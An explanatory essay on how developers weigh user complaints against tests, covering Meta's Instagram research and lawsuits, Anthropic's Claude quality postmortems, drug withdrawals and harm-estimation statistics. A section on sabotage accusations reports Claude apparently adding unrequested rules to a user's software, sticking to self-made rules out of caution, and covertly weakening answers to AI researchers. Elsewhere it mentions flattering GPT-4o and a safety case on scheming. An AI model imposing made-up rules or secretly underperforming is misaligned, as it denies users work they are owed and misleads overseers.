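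People can also use a product more than they want to. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* summarises internal research in which teenagers wished they could spend less time on Instagram but could not stop. Facebook's researchers called this "an addict's narrative". Another internal document recorded that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps, even though Instagram's minimum age of 13 should have excluded them.

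In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends, over passive viewing, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, from documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, how the company scored these interactions. A like was worth one point, a simple reshare five and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how closely the people were connected. Before those adjustments, a holiday photo with 100 likes would score 100, while a political insult with ten likes and ten long, furious comments would score 310.

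Internal researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it attracted comments and shares, and that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. This fairly answers the charge that the change caused polarisation, but not the narrower criticism that the score counted an argument as a meaningful interaction. Facebook later reduced the influence of predicted comments and reshares on political and health posts.

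Besides measuring engagement, Meta asked users how Instagram made them feel. The best-known result is a line from a 2019 presentation: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." According to a more carefully worded slide from March 2020, 32% of teenage girls reported that Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. In September 2021 Facebook objected that the figure covered only girls who had reported such problems. It added that on 11 other subjects, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who were struggling said that Instagram helped than said that it harmed. Facebook was right about the denominator. If, hypothetically, half of all girls had body image problems, 32% of them would be 16% of all girls. That would still be a very large number of people, and an average benefit for loneliness would not help a girl whose eating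 disorder was getting worse.

Neither side could establish Instagram's effect from these answers, because people are often wrong about why they feel bad. An experiment is better evidence, and a court filing by US school districts, which Reuters reported on in November 2025, describes one called Project Mercury that Meta ran with the survey company Nielsen in 2020. According to internal documents quoted in the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison of themselves with others. The school districts allege that Meta then ended the research and did not publish the results.

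Stone said that Meta had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs relied on cherry-picked quotations. According to the filing, staff had attributed the results to the "existing media narrative" about the company. A week is too short to reveal lasting effects, and expectation could explain some of the result, as with New Zealand's thyroid tablets, because participants knew that they had given up Facebook. But Meta's researchers could have foreseen the problem of expectation before they started, and a company that discovers it only after an unwelcome result invites suspicion. Publishing the study with its limitations would have let other researchers judge it. An engagement chart would have shown only a week of lost activity for participants who felt better without Facebook.

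### What juries made of the research

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman known as KGM, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and it had worsened her mental health. Jurors awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, with Meta responsible for 70%. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial, and Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube said it would also appeal. Meta maintains that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app."

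Hindustan Times writes that the jury relied heavily on internal documents and research. However, jurors don't publish their reasoning, and the few public remarks were about other things. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Ηττα* (2026) reports that they voted 10 to 2 against Meta, that one juror said they wanted the company to feel the penalty, and that Zuckerberg's testimony had struck them as inconsistent. The case also concerned features such as endless feeds and autoplay, because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The verdict therefore concerned the harm to one woman, as the Toyota verdict concerned one crash, and is not a finding that the BEEF survey was accurate.

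The day before, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and imposed a $375 million penalty. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too.

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17.1 billion to settle claims by a large group of other states, subject to court approval. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (2026) lists the company's obligations to teenagers, including making their accounts private by default, stopping adults they aren't connected with from messaging them, and limiting their use to two hours a day. Most of the advances recorded in BEEF came from strangers, mostly by private message, so the restriction on messages addresses what respondents had described. The announcement lists no duty to survey teenagers and publish the answers, which Béjar had asked Congress to require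 every quarter. Without such a survey, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the restriction works, because a fall in user reports could have other causes and prevalence would barely change.

In a separate trial that same month, a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user research because an earlier leak had shown that people would misinterpret and misrepresent it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. Some people have misread the research, as the claim about one in three girls shows, but outsiders could correct that claim only because the slide with the proper denominator had also leaked.

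## Claude's faulty answers in 2025, and how to weigh complaints against tests

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, and at first the company could not tell these complaints from the ones it always receives. The users were right, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that three bugs in the systems that run Claude had made some of its answers worse.

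The postmortem describes lower-quality answers rather than dangerous ones, so the episode is not direct evidence about safety, but it shows that users can find a fault that a developer's tests miss.

### Three bugs at once

| Bug | Models affected | Began | Fixed | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
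| Nonsensical characters and code errors | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | By 2 September | Not published |
| Claude overlooked the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | 4 to 12 September | Not published |

The first bug sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in much longer texts. Those servers answered the requests badly. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the problem much worse. A user's follow-up questions tended to go to the same wrong server, so one person could get a string of bad answers while a colleague had no trouble.

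The second bug occasionally made Claude produce text that made no sense, such as a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer. The third was in a shortcut for finding the most likely next words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. An older workaround had hidden this fault until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The same question could then get a good answer one time and a bad one the next, and turning on debugging tools could also change the result.

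Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, reproduces a notice in which Anthropic said the first bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That was true, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, someone who sends 45 has a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong server. The real pattern was less regular, but counting requests instead of people can still make a problem look rare, as counting events did with hate speech on Instagram.

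The notice listed the third bug as resolved for Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Users' complaints about Opus 3 then led Anthropic to undo the change for that model too, on 12 September.

### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measures. Engineers also try the model by hand, and a small group of users gets each change first. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the bugs because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and because the results were noisy.

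Noise in benchmark scores can hide such a bug. On a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 questions, where Claude normally answers 80% correctly, chance alone can easily move the score by a percentage point. If 0.8% of the questions go to a faulty server and Claude gets all of those wrong, the score falls by only 0.64 points. Anthropic also did not run its quality evaluations continuously on the live service, and a test that bypasses the live routing system cannot detect a routing error.

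Privacy rules slowed the investigation. To protect users, Anthropic limits engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not sent in as feedback, so engineers couldn't read many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. A thumbs-down was therefore useful even without a stated reason, because it made the conversation easier to inspect.

The complaints were also confusing because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints spiked on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. It could have found the connection sooner by sorting complaints by server. Suppose the company normally gets 1,000 complaints a day, including eight about answers from a particular group of servers. If a bug there adds 30 more, the daily total rises by 3%, which looks like noise, but complaints about those servers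 rise from eight to 38.

Anthropic did not publish a comparison of individual complaints with misrouted requests, so it is unclear how many of the people who complained in August had been affected by a bug. Some had probably just received a few poor answers by chance. Programmers were also unusually well placed to notice a decline, because faulty code often fails within minutes and they could remember what Claude had managed the week before. Someone whom Claude has misled about a friend's motives gets no such clear sign of the error.

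After the episode, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service. It added tests for unexpected characters and said it would build tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing privacy. It also asked users to keep sending reports.

### The same thing in 2026

About six months later, Claude Code users complained again and were right again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the tool.

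On 4 March 2026, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering. Users had complained that it thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Tests had shown that answers would be slightly worse but much faster. Users then complained that Claude seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The tests had measured the loss in quality, but the company had misjudged how much users would mind, which complaints are good at revealing.

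The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude was supposed to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead it did so at every later turn and became forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and staff trials. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

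The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to Claude to keep its answers short. Anthropic had found no decline in weeks of internal testing. While investigating the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

As in 2025, Anthropic at first struggled to tell the complaints from normal variation, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problems. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic has since promised broader tests for every change to Claude Code's instructions, and slower releases for changes that might make Claude less capable. More of its staff will also use the public version, since many had been using a different one.

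Users were right about the decline, but not all of their evidence was good. One benchmark score that circulated with the complaints had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. But the two runs used different sets of tasks, and the researcher Paul Calcraft found only a modest change on comparable ones, according to TechDefused's *Anthropic pushes back on claims of Claude degradation as user complaints mount*. Anthropic's two episodes also don't show that every such complaint is correct. In 2023 users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and OpenAI denied having made significant changes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

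### Accusations of sabotage

In November 2026 some users accused Claude of deliberately sabotaging their work. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied having trained it to do so. Playtech.ro's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, describes two of the complaints. The entrepreneur Pietro Schirano says that Claude sabotages AI research at every stage. Jake Kozloski, who founded a dating service, says that Claude secretly added rules to his software that ignored users' preferences about skin colour.

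Edwin Arbus of Anthropic attributes some of these cases to excessive caution, saying that in long tasks Claude can keep following rules it has made up. But users have reason to be suspicious, because in June Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5 gave some people working on AI development deliberately weakened answers without telling them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company disclosed this in the system card, a document published with a model describing its behaviour and testing. The company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It backed down after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage", and Arbus now calls the two-day episode a mistake.

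Anthropic also acknowledges that it used training to limit some abilities in the later Fable 5.2 that could speed up AI development, but it says ordinary programming is unaffected. If so, these limits might explain some of Schirano's complaints but not Kozloski's.

Claude's apologies can't prove it was at fault because, as the software founder Drew Breunig points out, a chatbot may accept blame even when its original decision was justified. A better test would give Claude many pairs of equally difficult tasks, one in each pair about AI research and the other about something else, and have programmers look for faults without knowing what the test was about. Repeating Kozloski's task 50 times would show whether the extra rules were a fluke. These tests could show whether users have a real problem, but not what Anthropic intended.

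### Reports that led to drug withdrawals

Medicines regulators have often acted on reports of individual cases without waiting for a formal study. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked for the best evidence available before each drug was first withdrawn. For 330 of the 462 drugs (71%, though the review's summary gives 72%), the best evidence was "anecdotal reports", mostly descriptions of particular patients. Randomised trials were the best evidence for only 27 drugs.

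The proportion has fallen from 85% in the 1950s to 35% since 2000, though the second figure covers only 26 drugs. Regulators now more often have stronger evidence than anecdotes when they withdraw a drug.

The median interval between the first reported reaction and a drug's first withdrawal was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that underreporting and the difficulty of proving cause contributed to the delay. They also note that anecdotal reports are often not followed by formal studies. Reactions to newer drugs were reported sooner after launch, but earlier reports did not reliably lead to faster withdrawals.

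The review covers only withdrawn drugs, so it cannot show how often similar reports were false alarms. Even some of the withdrawals may have been mistaken, since 179 of the drugs were withdrawn in only one country. The 71% therefore measures only how often regulators had no better evidence than anecdotes when they withdrew a drug.

Onakpoya and colleagues recommend starting formal studies sooner and considering temporary restrictions in the meantime. This should be easier for AI developers than for medicines regulators, because a developer can often restore an earlier version within a day or two, while a patient may have no good substitute for a drug.

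### What a complaint can refute

A single verified complaint can refute the claim that an assistant never does something. If a developer says its assistant never recommends a fatal dose, one confirmed conversation in which it did disproves the claim, however many users are satisfied.

Most safety claims allow for some failures, so refuting them takes more than one complaint. Suppose a developer claims that serious harm occurs in fewer than one conversation in a million. That allows about ten harms in 10 million conversations. If reviewers confirm that 25 user complaints from those conversations describe separate serious harms, the claim is almost certainly false, because a rate of one in a million would produce that many harms only about once in 20,000 such samples. Any unreported harms would strengthen the case against the claim.

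A low number of complaints is weak evidence of safety unless the developer knows what share of harms people report. So verified complaints set a minimum for the amount of harm but not a maximum. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't set even a minimum, because they measure approval.

### Finding the cases nobody reported

To estimate total harm, a developer has to look for cases itself. The simplest way is to read randomly chosen conversations. If reviewers find ten serious failures in 10,000 conversations, the estimated rate is one in 1,000, and the true rate probably lies between one in 2,100 and one in 540.

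Reviewers can better estimate how many conversations go badly, without reading more, by concentrating on those where harm is likely. Suppose 50,000 of a million conversations are about personal problems, and 500 of these go badly, as do 95 of the other 950,000. Reading 10,000 at random would turn up about six bad conversations, while reading 5,000 of each kind would turn up about 50. In the second sample, each bad personal conversation then counts as ten, and each other bad conversation as 190. The true total is 595, and the typical error in estimating it is about 150 with the weighted sample, compared with 240 with the random one.

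Surveys can find harms that happen after a conversation ends, such as an illness caused by bad medical advice. They should ask a random sample of users about specific experiences, as Instagram's BEEF survey did. Even then, they miss harms that people do not recognise.

People who have stopped using a product are harder to reach, and they may have had the worst experiences. Suppose a developer writes to 1,000 of them, 200 reply, and 20 of those describe a harm. The true share harmed could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the 800 who didn't reply were harmed, to 82%, if all of them were. The developer can narrow this range by choosing 80 of the 800 at random and trying hard to reach them. If it reaches all 80 and four describe a harm, that suggests about 40 cases among the 800. Adding the original 20 gives about 60, or 6% of the 1,000.

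A developer can also compare two lists of cases to estimate how many are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. For harms, the formula is:

**estimated total = cases in first list × cases in second list / cases in both**

Suppose complaints reveal 40 cases of harm, reviewers who read sampled conversations find 200, and four cases are in both lists. The reviewers found four of the 40 complaint cases, or 10%. If they also found 10% of all cases, the total is 200 divided by 0.1, or 2,000, of which the developer knows about 236.

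The estimate is rough because so few cases appear in both lists. Allowing for chance, the total could be anywhere from about 850 to 7,200. The estimate also depends on the four matches being correct. If reviewers got two of them wrong because the complaints were vague, the estimate should be 4,000.

The method assumes that the two lists are independent and that either could have included any case. Neither assumption is safe for chatbots. Obvious harms are more likely both to prompt a complaint and to be noticed by a reviewer, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If there were really 4,000 cases, independent lists would share about two, but this tendency could raise the overlap to four and so lower the estimate to 2,000. Harms that leave no trace in a conversation and that the user never notices cannot enter either list, so the estimate excludes them.

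The calculation also gives an estimate of the share of harms that people report, which complaints alone cannot provide. If 40 of 2,000 cases led to complaints, that share is 2%. The developer can use this figure to interpret later complaints until the reporting form changes or a news story makes people more likely to complain.

### What developers do with feedback now

In the review process that OpenAI described in May 2025, the company considered users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings at the last stage, after a model had passed its safety checks. The ratings were therefore evidence about the product, not part of the safety tests that could block a launch. They still helped persuade OpenAI to release the flattering version of GPT-4o, which led the company to promise that good ratings would no longer outweigh behaviour problems.

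In both of Anthropic's postmortems, user feedback after release prompted investigations and led the company to reverse changes. Neither postmortem describes a fixed number of complaints that would trigger an investigation.

Developers need more than complaints to find deliberate misuse, because a fraudster who gets good help from Claude has no reason to complain, and his victims may never learn that he used it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers operations that the company identified and stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and cyberattacks. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they don't show how common misuse is.

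Research on safety cases also gives evidence from actual use a small role. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that at most 10% linked their safety claims to monitoring after release and to decisions based on it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) does describe a hypothetical developer that keeps testing its safeguards after release, possibly with a bug bounty that pays outsiders for finding flaws. If the estimated risk approaches a set limit, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access. A bug bounty suits misuse better than a complaints form because it rewards people for reporting successful attacks they would otherwise have no reason to mention.

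Google DeepMind has written a safety case arguing that a model cannot scheme, meaning secretly work against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends stating in advance what should prompt a reassessment. Its examples are model updates, jumps in capability, changes in how people use the model and new information about threats. They don't include user complaints, though a verified complaint that contradicted a safety case would be a good reason to reopen it.

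A developer could write such a rule using the earlier figures. If its safety case allows ten harms in 10 million conversations and users report 2% of harms, the developer should expect 0.2 complaints, and the chance of two or more would be less than 2%. Two verified complaints would therefore be a good reason to reassess the safety case, even though they would look negligible on a chart of all complaints.

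*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* notes that the EU's AI Act and a United Nations resolution call for considering public feedback on AI systems after release, but only in general terms. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) argues that thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect a lot of shallow feedback that cannot capture safety problems or bias, and that there is little research on how to design something better.

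### Learning from use or testing first

The main argument for learning from real use is that nobody can foresee how people will use a product. OpenAI admitted that it had not focused on people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Tests written before that change would have covered the wrong conversations. Tests of Claude before its release also could not have caught the 2025 bugs, which entered the systems that run the model weeks or months later.

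But a developer that waits for complaints learns about a harm only after somebody has been hurt, usually somebody who never agreed to take part in a test. It will also learn little about harms that users don't notice or that they like, such as flattery.

The case for relying on pre-release tests is that they can reveal a danger before it reaches anyone. Testers can look for failures so rare and severe that waiting for the first real case would be unacceptable, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Tests also don't depend on users to notice or report a problem.

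A product can pass its tests and still go wrong, as Claude Code did in March 2026. Developers also keep changing products after release, so a good test result can soon be out of date.

How much a developer should rely on complaints or tests depends on how severe a harm is and how easily people notice it. A developer can reasonably learn about stray Thai characters in answers from complaints, because users notice them at once and the damage is small. Even one real case of a model helping with weapons is too many, so developers have to test for that before release. Flattery and dependence are harder cases because they are neither obvious to users nor severe in a single conversation. A developer needs to test for them before release and randomly sample conversations afterwards.

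When tests and complaints disagree, a developer could investigate whenever either suggests a problem. Suppose tests catch 60% of harmful updates and complaints catch 30%. If the two are independent, together they catch 72%. But if each also raises a false alarm about 10% of good updates, the developer will investigate about 19% of good updates unnecessarily. That rate is reasonable if an investigation means a short delay and a second look, but too high if every alarm means withdrawing a product that people rely on.
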